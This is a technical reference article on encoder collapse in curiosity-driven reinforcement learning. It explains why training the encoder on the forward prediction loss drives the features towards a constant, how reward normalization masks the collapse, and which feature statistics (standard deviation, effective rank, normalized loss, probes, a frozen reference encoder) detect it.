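# Encoder collapse in curiosity-driven reinforcement learning: why it happens, how to detect it and how to prevent it

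## Prediction error as a reward, and where the encoder comes in

Curiosity-driven reinforcement learning trains software agents to explore by rewarding them whenever a learned model fails to predict what happens next. This steers them towards places that the model still predicts badly. In most versions, a neural network called the encoder turns each observation into a short list of numbers, called features, and the model predicts these features rather than raw images. Encoder collapse happens when the encoder produces the same list for every observation. The model's predictions are then perfect, so the reward is zero everywhere and no longer guides the agent.

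### Sparse rewards and prediction error

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that controls, for example, a game character or a robot arm) interacts with an environment in discrete steps. At step t it receives an observation xₜ, such as a camera image, and takes an action aₜ. The environment returns the next observation xₜ₊₁ and a number, the reward. The step from xₜ through aₜ to xₜ₊₁ is called a transition. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its weights to raise the expected sum of future rewards. *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives the textbook objective, in which a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, with γ between 0 and 1, so that near rewards count more than distant ones.

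All of this assumes that the agent receives rewards. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) used a navigation task in which rewards are rare. The task runs in VizDoom, a research platform based on the 3-D shooter Doom. Its map has nine rooms connected by corridors, and the agent can move forward, move left, move right or do nothing. It earns +1 for finding a vest and zero for everything else, and each episode lasts at most 2,100 steps. Even an optimal policy needs about 350 steps to reach the vest from the farthest room. An untrained policy acts more or less at random and is unlikely ever to get there, so the agent keeps finishing episodes with a total reward of zero and can't learn from them which actions were better than others. Researchers call this kind of reward sparse.

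Curiosity adds a second reward, which the agent computes itself at every step. Alongside the policy, the agent trains a forward model, a network that predicts what comes next from the current situation and the action. A large prediction error suggests that the agent has spent little time in this part of the environment, or that this part behaves in complicated ways. Either could be a reason to return, so the error is used as the reward. As the forward model learns from the transitions that the policy collects, its error on familiar ones falls, and the larger rewards shift to transitions it still predicts poorly. Pathak and colleagues add this reward to the one from the environment. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, most of them Atari games.

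Using prediction error as a reward goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) restated his scheme from the year before, in which a controller receives reinforcement whenever its world model predicts wrongly and gets "bored" once the model predicts well. He also saw that inherently unpredictable events would keep producing reward forever, and proposed rewarding the model's improvement instead of its error. *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements* (Schmidhuber, 2005) dates the two principles to 1990 and 1991 respectively.

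Most of the work discussed below uses the older principle of rewarding the agent for prediction error. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) write this reward as the distance between the predicted and actual next states, and they class the reward of Pathak and colleagues as the same distance measured in a learned feature space. Bhaskara and Wang's own variant subtracts an estimate of the error that training cannot remove.

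### Three networks and one formula

The curiosity reward on a transition is

rₜ = ‖ f(φ(xₜ), aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁) ‖²

where φ is the encoder, f is the forward model, and the double bars with the square mean: take the difference in each feature, square it, and add up the squares. Pathak and colleagues multiply the result by a constant, which changes nothing of substance.

Three networks learn at once. The encoder turns an observation into features. In the experiments of Pathak and colleagues, an observation is a stack of four grey-scale frames of 42 by 42 pixels, and the encoder reduces these 7,056 numbers to 288. The forward model takes the current features and the action and predicts the next features. It is trained to lower the forward loss, which is the squared distance in the formula. The policy chooses the actions and is trained to raise the expected sum of that same loss. The two are designed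 to work against each other, with the policy seeking out prediction errors that the forward model then learns to remove.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a VizDoom agent is in a corridor, facing a doorway, and its encoder has only two features. The current frame has features (0.2, 0.5), and the policy picks "move forward". The forward model has trained mostly on corridors, so it predicts a small change, to (0.4, 0.5). But the step brings a new room into view, and the encoder maps the new frame to (1.0, 1.3). The prediction is off by −0.6 and −0.8, and the reward is the sum of the squared errors, 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.00. For a step along the familiar corridor, the prediction might have been off by 0.1 in one feature, giving a reward of 0.01. Training therefore makes the policy more likely to go through the doorway, but it also moves the forward model's prediction for the doorway towards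 (1.0, 1.3). After enough visits the prediction is (0.9, 1.3), the reward for the doorway is also 0.01, and the larger rewards are further on.

Squared distance has a probabilistic justification. Burda and colleagues start from surprisal, −log p(φ(xₜ₊₁) | xₜ, aₜ), the negative log-probability that the forward model assigned to the encoding of the actual next observation. If the forward model's output is the mean of a Gaussian with fixed variance σ², surprisal equals the squared distance divided by 2σ², plus a constant. Rewarding squared error therefore ranks all transitions in the same order as rewarding surprisal.

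The fall from 1.00 to 0.01 makes training harder because a policy usually trains together with a second network that estimates the sum of future rewards, and this network learns slowly when the scale of the rewards keeps drifting. The usual fix is reward normalization, which divides the curiosity reward by a running estimate of its standard deviation. Burda and colleagues use the standard deviation of the discounted sum of rewards, and *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports a version that divides by a running mean of the absolute error. Normalization keeps the proportions between the rewards for different transitions but discards their absolute size. With a divisor of 0.5, rewards of 1.00 and 0.01 become 2.00 and 0.02. If every raw reward later shrinks tenfold, the divisor also shrinks tenfold once the running estimate has caught up, and the policy again receives 2.00 and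 0.02.

### Why predict features and not pixels

The formula does not require a trained encoder. With φ(x) = x, the forward model predicts the next image pixel by pixel, and the reward is the pixel error. Pathak and colleagues argue against this with the example of an agent watching tree leaves in a breeze. The breeze is hard to model, and the pixel position of each leaf is even harder to predict, so the prediction error stays high however long the agent watches. The agent keeps receiving reward even though the leaves have no bearing on anything it does or could do. An agent trained on this reward can therefore get stuck watching the tree.

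"Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction" sorts whatever can change an observation into three groups: things the agent controls, things it can't control but that affect it, such as a vehicle with another driver, and things it neither controls nor is affected by, such as leaves. Good features for curiosity would represent only the first two groups, so the forward loss would measure the agent's ignorance about things that matter to it. This describes what the features should represent but not how to learn them, since the agent isn't told which things belong to which group. It also wouldn't solve every problem with noise, because an agent may control a source of randomness, and the features would then include that source.

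The pixel problem persists in current systems. The forward model in *Remember to be Curious* (2026) builds a 3-D model of the scene as the agent moves and renders a predicted view from the next position. The method blurs and down-samples both the predicted and real views before comparing them, because fine visual detail would otherwise produce errors unrelated to exploration. These steps amount to a fixed, hand-chosen encoder, which removes small texture but cannot distinguish a large swaying branch from an opening door.

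The encoder can also take inputs other than images. *CIG-RL* (2026) applies the same design to source-term estimation, the task of working out where an emission comes from and how strong it is. Its encoder takes features of the agent's current beliefs, which a particle filter represents as a set of weighted guesses, and the forward loss on the encoded beliefs serves as the curiosity reward.

In all these cases, the encoder is meant to discard information. Collapse takes this to the extreme, discarding the doors along with the leaves, so it is hard to define the encoder's job in a way that rules collapse out.

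### Which loss should train the encoder?

The main question in designing a curiosity reward is which loss, if any, should train the encoder. The encoder is a network, and the designer can leave its weights at their random initial values, train them on a separate task, or train them on the forward loss. The designer can also combine or restrain these options in many ways.

Training the encoder on the forward loss is convenient, but it can make the encoder collapse. The agent already computes this loss at every step. The encoder and forward model form one differentiable chain, so the gradient that trains the forward model can also train the encoder with little extra computation and no additional network or objective to balance. Most deep learning also trains the whole chain on its final loss. The forward loss even seems to help with the leaves, because their positions are unpredictable and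 an encoder that drops them makes the loss smaller. However, the forward model's input and its target both come from the encoder, so the encoder can bring the loss to zero by giving every observation the same features, and the reward then goes to zero too.

Pathak and colleagues had their encoder learn features from which a second network can infer the action between two consecutive observations, rather than relying on the forward loss alone. Later work has tried many other approaches, but according to *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026), how to train a feature space that suits this kind of exploration and withstands noise "remains open".

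The target is the feature vector the forward model has to predict, φ(xₜ₊₁), which was (1.0, 1.3) at the doorway. A stop-gradient is an instruction to the training software to treat a quantity as a constant when it differentiates the loss. Without one, a training step can reduce the error at the doorway either by moving the prediction towards (1.0, 1.3) or by changing the encoder so that the new room has different features. A stop-gradient on the target keeps the loss from changing the encoder through φ(xₜ₊₁). It affects the update but not the value of the loss. The encoder also produces φ(xₜ), which the prediction depends on, so the forward loss still changes the encoder through φ(xₜ) unless a second stop-gradient blocks it there. With both stop-gradients, the forward loss trains only the forward model.

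A current robotics system, described in *Learning to See through Action* (Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues, 2026), works in this last way. It trains simulated robot arms with no task reward. Its encoder is half of an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, and it learns only from the reconstruction error, not from the forward model's loss. The policy's reward is a weighted sum of the reconstruction error and the forward model's prediction error. On 3,000 separately generated images, adding the raw prediction error to the reward lowered the final reconstruction error by 6.8% compared with rewarding reconstruction error alone. Adding only the prediction error above its expected level lowered it by 14.5%. Rewarding prediction error alone lowered it by 3.7%, which is too small a difference to rely on because results for the full method varied by about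 4% (one standard deviation) across three random seeds. The experiments measure only how well the system reconstructs images, not whether the features help with a task.

The policy in this system also takes the encoder's features as its input. In Pathak and colleagues' design, the policy has its own convolutional layers and reads the frames directly, so if the encoder collapsed, the policy would lose its curiosity reward but could still get information from the frames. In the robot system, a collapse would also remove the information the policy gets from the encoder's features.

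The plain prediction-error reward has also performed well against newer alternatives. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 intrinsic rewards in the same type of agent, which learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on imagined experience. Prediction error computed directly on the model's internal state brought an average gain of 17.7% across nine settings, against 12.8% for the method of Pathak and colleagues, which learns separate features. More elaborate rewards did better in some cases, with gains of up to 25.8%. A stop-gradient always separates the reward module from the world model, so the reward affects the model only through the experience it leads the agent to collect. One of the paper's three methods for training the world model reconstructs observations. The other two work on the encoder's output instead,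 and both include an extra term to prevent collapse.

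## Why the forward loss rewards a constant encoder

The forward loss measures only the distance between prediction and target, so it falls whether the forward model learns more or the encoder makes the features easier to predict. Features that never vary are the easiest to predict, so the loss favors an encoder that gives every observation the same features.

### The constant solution

Suppose the encoder outputs the same vector c for every observation, so φ(x) = c, and the forward model returns c whenever its input is c, whatever the action, so f(c, a) = c. The forward loss on any transition is then

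‖ f(φ(xₜ), aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁) ‖² = ‖ c − c ‖² = 0

If the encoder maps every observation to the same vector and the forward model predicts that vector, the loss is zero. A squared distance cannot be negative, so no other pair of networks does better. This holds for data from any environment. Ordinary networks can also represent this solution easily. If the weights in the encoder's last layer are zero, its output is that layer's bias, which is constant. The forward model can output a constant in the same way, or copy the encoding it receives as input.

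Hlynsson, Schüler and colleagues (2020), in *Latent representation prediction networks*, encountered this problem when they trained an encoder and a forward model together for planning, using the same loss. They compare it to Slow Feature Analysis, an older method for finding features that change as little as possible over time. Constant features satisfy that goal perfectly, so the method needs an explicit constraint to exclude them.

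Huang (2026), in *SJEPA*, gives a formal version for models that predict the features of a missing or future part of the data. His loss adds penalties on the complexity of the forward model. If the encoder can be constant, and some forward model with the lowest possible penalty maps that constant to itself, then that encoder and forward model together are a global minimum of the whole loss. Setting the penalty weights to zero gives the plain forward loss. Huang adds that the constant can be any vector, so collapsed features don't vary but need not be zero.

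A stop-gradient does not remove this minimum, because it does not change the value of the loss. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) proves that a constant encoder is a global minimum of an image-prediction loss with a stop-gradient on the target.

The network that estimates future reward also trains on its own outputs, but it doesn't have this problem. It usually learns from the reward just received plus its own estimate at the next step. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the received reward ties those estimates to something outside the network. The forward loss has no such term, since both the prediction and its target come from the encoder.

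### Why gradient descent moves towards it

Gradient descent on the forward loss moves the encoder directly toward a useless minimum, where its output is constant. Training doesn't reach every such minimum, but a one-dimensional example, which is this reference's own calculation, shows why it moves toward this one.

Let the observation be a single number x, such as a position on a line. The agent's action a shifts it, and the environment adds noise e, which is independent of x and a and has mean zero and variance s²:

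x′ = x + a + e

The encoder multiplies the observation by one trainable weight, φ(x) = w x. Assume that the forward model is always optimal for the current encoder. It knows the current features w x and the action, and the noise averages to zero, so its best prediction is w x + w a. The true next features are w x + w a + w e. The prediction misses by w e, and the average forward loss is

L = w² s²

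The forward model cannot reduce this any further, because nobody can predict e. The encoder can, by making w smaller. The derivative of L with respect to w is 2 w s², so a gradient step of size h changes w to

w − h · 2 w s² = w (1 − 2 h s²)

Every step multiplies w by the same factor, which is below 1 for any small step size, so w decays exponentially. With s² = 1 and h = 0.05, the factor is 0.9. If w starts at 1, it is 0.35 after 10 steps and about 0.005 after 50. The average curiosity reward equals the forward loss, so it falls with the square of w, from 1 to about 0.00003 over those 50 steps, even though the environment is as unpredictable as it was at the start.

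The derivative is 2 w s² whether the forward model stays fixed or adapts during each step, because small changes to an optimal forward model have no first-order effect on the loss. The entire gradient in this example reaches w through the target, which is why the stop-gradient matters so much later.

*Connecting Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture with Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2024) derives the same kind of exponential decay to zero for an image model with a linear predictor and no stop-gradient. Tang and colleagues also saw features collapse under the full gradient in small random environments, even when the forward model was optimal at every step.

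### The scaling rule

The decay in the example follows from a rule that holds for any encoder with squared distance. If all the features are multiplied by a number k, the attainable forward loss, meaning the loss with the best possible forward model, changes by a factor of k². This is because a forward model can divide its input features by k, make the old prediction and multiply the result by k, which gives k times the old error before squaring. Halving all the features therefore reduces the reward for the step through the doorway from 1.00 to 0.25, although the agent knows as much about the doorway as before.

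An encoder with a positive attainable loss can't be a minimum, because shrinking its features by 1% would lower the loss by about 2%. If the forward model is optimal and the encoder's last layer can rescale its output, as a plain linear layer can, gradient descent can stop only where the loss is zero. The loss is zero when the features are constant, or when they vary but the forward model predicts them perfectly.

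The rule also means that the size of a curiosity reward is meaningless unless the scale of the features is fixed. Huang notes that his complexity score similarly changes with feature scale, and he recommends an explicit convention, such as unit variance for each feature.

An encoder whose features have shrunk has not necessarily collapsed. With w = 0.005, the feature w x still determines x exactly, and a network that reads it can multiply it by 200 to recover x. Reward normalization similarly rescales the reward. If every feature shrank at the same rate, a normalized reward could remain usable for a long time, until rounding errors or the small constant that programmers usually add to the divisor dominated. But features generally shrink at different rates.

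### The worst-predicted features vanish first

The agent now observes two independent numbers, each with its own encoder weight. The first number is almost fully predictable, with a noise variance of 0.01, and the second has a noise variance of 1. The loss is 0.01 w₁² + w₂². Both weights start at 1, and with h = 0.05 each step multiplies w₁ by 0.999 and w₂ by 0.9.

| Gradient steps | Predictable feature: weight | Predictable feature: average reward | Noisy feature: weight | Noisy feature: average reward |
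|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.0100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.0098 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.0096 | 0.12 | 0.015 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.0090 | 0.005 | 0.00003 |

The predictable feature needs about 5,300 steps to shrink as far as the noisy one does in 50. For most of that time the agent's encoder is partially collapsed, with the predictable feature nearly intact and the noisy one practically gone. The noisy feature produced 99% of the reward at the start, but after 50 steps more than 99% comes from the small residual noise in the predictable feature. Reward normalization makes this worse by scaling that small reward back up to full strength, so the policy learns to seek out errors that were negligible when training began.

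If the noisy feature represents leaves moving in the wind, dropping it helps. But an unfamiliar room also produces large prediction errors. The agent could learn to predict the room but never the leaves, and the squared distance on a single transition doesn't distinguish between them. The encoder therefore begins to drop whatever the forward model currently predicts badly, including the learnable features that curiosity was supposed to lead the agent to explore.

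When the forward model can learn to remove an error, the outcome depends on how quickly it learns relative to the encoder. In the earlier one-dimensional example, now without noise, let the forward model predict the next feature as the current one plus b · a, where b is a trainable weight. Because b starts at zero, the model initially predicts that actions have no effect. The true change in the feature is w a, so the loss is proportional to (w − b)². The gradient pushes b up towards w, which improves the forward model, but it also pushes w down towards b with equal strength, which shrinks the feature. If w starts at 1 and both weights use the same step size, they meet at 0.5, where the loss is zero but the feature has lost half its scale. If the forward model's step size is nine times larger, they meet at 0.9.

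In a single room, the encoder weight w stops shrinking once the forward model predicts perfectly. But curiosity keeps taking the agent to new rooms, where the forward model has to start again. Suppose that each room needs its own forward-model weight b, starting at zero, while all rooms share w. With equal step sizes, the sum of w and all the b's stays constant during training, so w is 1/(n + 1) after the agent has learned n rooms perfectly. Ten rooms leave it at about 0.09, even though none of them contains any noise. By the scaling rule, the reward for a comparable surprise in the eleventh room is then less than 1% of what it was in the first.

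Real networks are more complicated than this example. Learning in one room usually helps in the next, and a forward model that starts out overestimating the effect of actions would pull w upwards. The size of the effect on w therefore depends heavily on the starting weights and the relative learning speeds. The example still suggests that a fast-learning forward model offers some protection against collapse, but only collapse caused by errors it can learn to remove.

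### When the pressure disappears

A constant encoder always has zero forward loss, but training moves towards one only under certain conditions. In the one-dimensional example with an optimal forward model, setting s² = 0 makes the factor 1 − 2 h s² equal to 1, so w does not change. If the environment is deterministic and the forward model predicts it perfectly, informative features already give zero loss, so a constant encoder would not lower it.

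Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, make this precise for agents that learn features by predicting them. Holding the agent's past observations and its action fixed, they show that the expected forward loss splits into two parts:

expected forward loss = ‖ prediction − average next features ‖² + variance of the next features

The first part is what the forward model hasn't yet learned. The second comes from the environment's randomness after encoding, and equals w² s² in the one-dimensional example. A perfect forward model removes only the first part. Ni and colleagues also isolate the extra gradient that flows through the target without a stop-gradient. Once the forward model matches the average next features, this gradient is zero in a deterministic environment but can be non-zero in a random one.

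Subtracting the variance would leave only the first part to train the encoder on, but the variance is hard to estimate. Ni and colleagues explain that an unbiased estimate requires two independent samples of what happens next after the same action in the same situation, and an agent that acts once and moves on gets only one. A simulator that can save and restore its state could supply the second sample, but most training setups don't do this.

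The encoder can also collapse in deterministic environments. An agent that sees only part of its surroundings can't predict what lies behind a door it has never opened, even if the building never changes. Kooi, Hoogendoorn and Francois-Lavet (2022), in *Disentangled (Un)Controllable Features*, assumed deterministic transitions but still added a loss term that pushes the features of different observations apart, because minimizing the forward loss is prone to collapse. When they switched from a few fixed mazes to a practically unlimited number of random ones, they needed a second such term to keep the features of the agent's own position from collapsing. This fits the idea that what the forward model hasn't yet learned drives collapse, although the experiment wasn't designed to test it.

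The clearest theoretical parallel comes from classification. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) represents each data sample and each class label as a freely movable vector, and training pulls each sample and its label together. If every sample belongs to exactly one class, nothing collapses, and each label settles at a weighted average of where it and its samples started, much as w and b meet partway in the noiseless example. The paper then ties a fraction r of the samples to all the labels at once, to represent data that no model can classify consistently. These samples pull all the labels to a single point, however small r is.

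The speed of this collapse is proportional to r, just as the decay of w depends on s². With r = 0.05, the labels merge about 20 times more slowly than the ordinary samples converge to their labels, so training looks healthy at first. When Yao and colleagues trained real networks on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, training accuracy rose quickly and then declined, while the loss kept falling. Adding a trainable linear map between samples and labels, which acts roughly like a forward model, did not help by itself. Without a stop-gradient, complete collapse was still the only state in which training could settle. The model has no actions or policy, so it supports the mechanism but can't be used to predict how fast a curious agent would collapse.

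### A cosine loss fixes the scale only

Much of the problem comes from shrinking features, so a natural remedy is a loss that does not depend on their size. A cosine loss compares only the directions of the prediction and the target, and reaches its minimum of −1 when they point the same way. Ni and colleagues note that this amounts to squared distance after rescaling both vectors to length one. Multiplying the features by k therefore doesn't change the loss, and the k² rule no longer applies.

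But a constant vector has a constant direction, and Hong (2026) proves in *Conditional Predictive Sufficient Statistics for Visual Representation Learning* that a constant non-zero encoder reaches a loss of −1, with or without a stop-gradient. In the paper's small image experiments, removing the stop-gradient brought the loss to −1.000 and reduced the effective rank of the features, which is roughly the number of directions they spread over. On MNIST, the rank was 17.1 with the stop-gradient and 4.0 without it. The drop on CIFAR-10 was larger, with a rank of 21.0 before the change and only 2.1 after it. These were short runs with one random seed each. On CIFAR-10, a simple classifier did no worse with the collapsed model than with the original, so a low rank doesn't always destroy the information a particular task needs.

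A cosine loss stops the encoder from driving a curious agent's reward to zero in the easiest way, by shrinking all its features together. The encoder can still do so more slowly by shrinking the unpredictable features relative to the rest. In the two-feature example, as w₂ falls, the direction of the feature vector depends more and more on the predictable feature.

### Why the policy cannot undo the collapse

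Tang and colleagues analyse an agent whose policy stays fixed. In curiosity-driven learning the policy changes too, and it is trained to increase the prediction error that the encoder is trained to reduce. Even so, the policy cannot be counted on to find new prediction errors as fast as the encoder removes old ones. The argument for this claim, like the worked examples, is this reference's own.

The policy affects only which transitions occur, while the encoder determines the reward for every transition, including those the agent has never tried. A constant encoder with a matching forward model holds the reward at zero, its minimum, whatever the policy does. In game theory terms, the game between policy and encoder has a value of zero, and the encoder can secure it with a single strategy.

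A policy that seeks out errors can speed up the collapse. Suppose that the agent in the one-dimensional example can stay in a quiet room, where the noise variance is 1, or a noisy one, where it is 4. For any given encoder, the noisy room gives four times the reward, so the policy learns to go there. The encoder then trains on noisier data, and each step multiplies w by 0.6 instead of 0.9. After two steps, the agent gets a smaller reward than if it had stayed in the quiet room (0.52 against 0.66). After ten steps, the figures are about 0.00015 and 0.12. The reward gives the policy no signal to go back, because at every step the noisy room still gives four times the reward that the quiet one would with the same encoder.

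Once the encoder is constant, every policy earns a curiosity reward of zero, so the reward gives no signal for improving the policy. The encoder also stops changing, because the loss is at its minimum on every possible transition and its gradient is zero whatever data the agent collects. In practice, an encoder may be nearly constant on the observations it was trained on but still produce different features for a very different observation. A policy that reached such an observation by chance would receive a reward, and the next updates would begin to remove that reward.

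If the encoder were trained to raise the error, as the policy is, it would fail in the opposite way. Because the error grows with the scale of the features, the encoder could increase the reward without limit just by enlarging them.

Collapse can be prevented by also training the encoder to predict reward from the environment. This helps least when rewards are sparse, which is when agents most need curiosity. Ni and colleagues report that CRAR, an earlier agent that trained its encoder on both future rewards and the forward loss, collapsed when rewards were scarce. Its designers added terms to keep the features spread out. In the VizDoom task described earlier, the reward is zero on every step until the agent finds the vest, so a constant encoder is enough to predict it perfectly until then.

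## Detecting collapse in a running agent

A falling forward loss can mean that the forward model is learning or that the encoder is collapsing, and the curve looks the same in both cases. Adding loss terms that keep the features spread out doesn't make the two easier to tell apart. *UWM-JEPA* (2026), a paper on predictive world models, explains that these terms settle near their target values, so the total loss levels off at about the same non-zero number whether or not the encoder has collapsed.

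Forward loss is also a poor way to choose which saved copy of a network to keep, because a collapsed encoder would rank first. Huang compares validation errors only among encoders that have passed tests for collapse.

### What reward normalization hides

When the encoder collapses, the curiosity reward falls along with the loss. Reward normalization hides this warning sign because it keeps the reward the policy receives at its usual scale, however small the raw reward has become.

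Suppose the standard deviation of an agent's raw rewards is 0.5 when the agent is healthy and 0.00001 after a collapse. Two steps along the same corridor now earn 0.00001 and 0.00003. The rewards differ because a flickering lamp still slightly affects the features. Normalization divides them by the standard deviation, which gives 1 and 3. The policy receives rewards of the usual size, and training pushes it to repeat whatever led to the second one. The small constant that programmers add to the divisor doesn't prevent this, because adding 10⁻⁸ changes the divisor by only 0.1%.

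Pathak and colleagues tested a meaningless reward in VizDoom by replacing the curiosity reward with uniform, Gaussian or Laplacian noise at various settings. None of these agents reached the vest, which the curious agent found reliably from the same starting room. A collapsed encoder's leftover error can depend on what the agent sees, so it isn't pure noise, but there is no reason to expect it to lead the agent to unexplored rooms.

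Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, measured this amplification in language-model agents. The agents earned a small reward for predicting the next observation accurately, the opposite of a curiosity reward, and the training method divided rewards by their standard deviation within a group of attempts. When every attempt in a group failed the task, most of the remaining variation came from the prediction reward, and the division scaled that variation up to the usual size. Changing the weight on this reward from 0.01 to 0.1 had no clear effect on the size of the rescaled signal. All three agents ended with success rates of 1% or less. Removing only the division restored performance to the level of agents without the prediction reward. The paper is a single-author preprint about a different kind of reward, but the algebra of the division is the same.

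Novelty rewards have a similar problem. According to *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a novelty score normalized within each batch can keep ranking episodes even as they become more alike.

A designer should therefore log the raw reward and the divisor. In the example, the divisor falls by a factor of 50,000. To find the cause, the designer also has to look at the features, because the raw reward falls both when the encoder collapses and when the forward model has learned everything within reach.

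### Five checks on the features

The checks need a fixed set of a few thousand transitions, saved early in training from as many places as possible. Fresh data alone can falsely suggest collapse, because an agent that stays in one room collects similar frames, and even a healthy encoder gives similar frames similar features.

The first thing to compute is the standard deviation of each feature j over the saved set, where μⱼ is the feature's mean:

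σⱼ = √( average of (φⱼ(x) − μⱼ)² )

In a healthy run, the standard deviation of each feature stays near its early value or grows. It falls by orders of magnitude for all features in a collapse, and for only some in a partial collapse. Published thresholds vary widely. *JEPA for RL* (2025) reports that the average variance drops below 10⁻⁷ in a collapse, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.0003. *Clin-JEPA* (2026), a study of patient records, sets the limit at 0.05, or 7% of the healthy value. A percentage of the run's starting value is a safer threshold because the scale of a network's output is arbitrary. However, the standard deviation alone can't distinguish collapse from scale shrinkage. One model in *Clin-JEPA* fell below the limit mainly because its features had become about 16 times smaller, but they still spread over nearly as many directions as before.

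The second check is the effective rank. Let λᵢ be the eigenvalues of the feature covariance matrix, which are the variances along its independent directions, and let qᵢ be each one's share of the total:

effective rank = exp( −Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ )

If the variance is spread equally over r directions, the effective rank is r. A healthy encoder need not use every available direction. In *Anisotropic Representations Improve Planning in JEPA World Models* (2026), the effective rank ranged from 74 to 111 for encoders with 192 features. *UWM-JEPA* counts anything below 2 as a failure. The measure ignores scale, so features containing only tiny, uncorrelated noise score as well as good ones, which is why the standard deviation is the first check. Designers also need to know whether their software subtracts the mean before computing the effective rank; *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) gives formulas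 for both versions. Without the subtraction, a large constant offset shared by all observations pulls the result towards 1 even if the features vary usefully around it.

The third check is the forward loss divided by the total variance of the target features:

normalized loss = average forward loss / Σⱼ σⱼ²

*Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reports prediction error as a ratio to the error from always guessing the average features. A value of 1 means that the forward model does no better than that guess, and 0 means perfect prediction. Shrinking all the features by the same factor doesn't change the ratio. A healthy learner shows a falling ratio and steady standard deviations in its features. However, a low ratio can be misleading. Consecutive frames look alike, so a model that copies the current features can already score far below 1, and the designer should compute that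 score for comparison. The ratio also falls when the encoder drops whatever the forward model couldn't predict.

A probe tests whether the features still contain something useful. It is a small model, often just a linear regression, that predicts the agent's position from the features while the encoder stays fixed:

R² = 1 − (probe's mean squared error) / (variance of the position)

An R² near 1 means the position is easy to read from the features, and an R² near 0 means the probe failed to recover it. If the position is unknown, the probe can instead predict the action from two consecutive feature vectors, and its accuracy can be compared with that of always guessing the most common action. The designer should fit the probe on some episodes and test it on others, because neighboring frames are nearly identical. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) reports each probe's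 error as a percentage of the error of a control trained on shuffled targets, so 100% means the probe does no better than the control.

*UWM-JEPA* sets its failure threshold at a probe R² of 0.05, but an encoder close to collapse can still pass, because regression can multiply a tiny variation by a huge weight. *Kepler-Encoder-v0.1* (2026), a paper on features for robots, recommends effective rank partly because it detects collapses that a probe misses.

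An encoder can also pass the first two checks while ignoring what it should represent. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) trained encoders on short videos of a moving dot, with background noise that stayed fixed within each video but differed between videos. An encoder that copies the background and ignores the dot has zero forward loss, and its features vary and are uncorrelated across videos, so it passes both checks. A linear probe could not accurately locate the dot from the trained encoders' features, although the same methods worked well when the noise changed every frame.

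The last check needs a second encoder, φ₀, frozen at its random initial weights, and a second forward model, f₀, trained on its features with the same transitions:

reference loss = average of ‖ f₀(φ₀(xₜ), aₜ) − φ₀(xₜ₊₁) ‖² / total variance of φ₀

The frozen encoder can't collapse during training, so the reference loss on the saved set falls only if f₀ learns. If both losses fall, the agent is probably learning. If the main loss falls sharply and the reference loss hardly moves, the main encoder's features have probably become easier to predict. That isn't always bad, since the random features may include details, such as leaves, that a good encoder drops. The probe is still needed to check whether the encoder has also dropped something useful. Comparing the two losses is this report's own suggestion, not an established test.

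### One batch, five readings

Suppose the saved set has 1,000 transitions, a quarter of them ending in each corner of a square map, and the encoder has two features. At the start, the first feature is +1 in the east and −1 in the west, and the second is +1 in the north and −1 in the south. The forward model predicts the first well, with a squared error of 0.01, and the second hardly at all, with a squared error of 0.99. The forward loss is the sum, 1.00, and dividing it by the features' total variance of 2 gives 0.5.

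The table shows this starting point and four possible later states of the run. In the last three, the transitions are as hard to predict as at the start.

| Reading | Start | Forward model has learned | All features shrunk tenfold | North–south feature lost | Complete collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward loss | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Standard deviations | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.1, 0.1 | 1, 0.01 | 0.0022, 0.0022 |
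| Effective rank | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Normalized loss | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| Probe R², north–south | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reference loss | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Three of the later runs have a forward loss of 0.01, but the forward model has learned something in only one of them. In another, the features have shrunk, so their standard deviations are lower and the normalized loss hasn't changed. In the remaining run, the encoder has lost the north–south feature. The normalized loss there is almost as low as in the run that learned, but the standard deviations, the rank or the probe can show that the feature is missing.

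In the last column, both features are a constant plus a little random noise. The effective rank is 2.0, the maximum for two features, because the noise spreads evenly over both directions. If the noise is Gaussian, the raw rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.00001, as in the corridor example, but normalization would scale them up to the usual size before they reach the policy.

### Measurements from other kinds of agent

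A non-exhaustive literature search found no experiment that measured these quantities in a curiosity-driven agent while its encoder collapsed. The closest evidence comes from planners and from agents trained on ordinary rewards.

The main system in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026), LeWorldModel, trains an encoder and a forward model together, with a regularizer that keeps the features spread out. To act, it predicts the outcomes of many action sequences and favors those whose predicted features are closest to those of a goal image. An appendix reports results without the regularizer. The error of predictions five model steps ahead fell to about 0.000002 on all four tasks, less than a ten-thousandth of the error with the regularizer, but success rates also fell, from 92% to 2%, 88% to 40%, 55.6% to 18%, and 74% to 48%.

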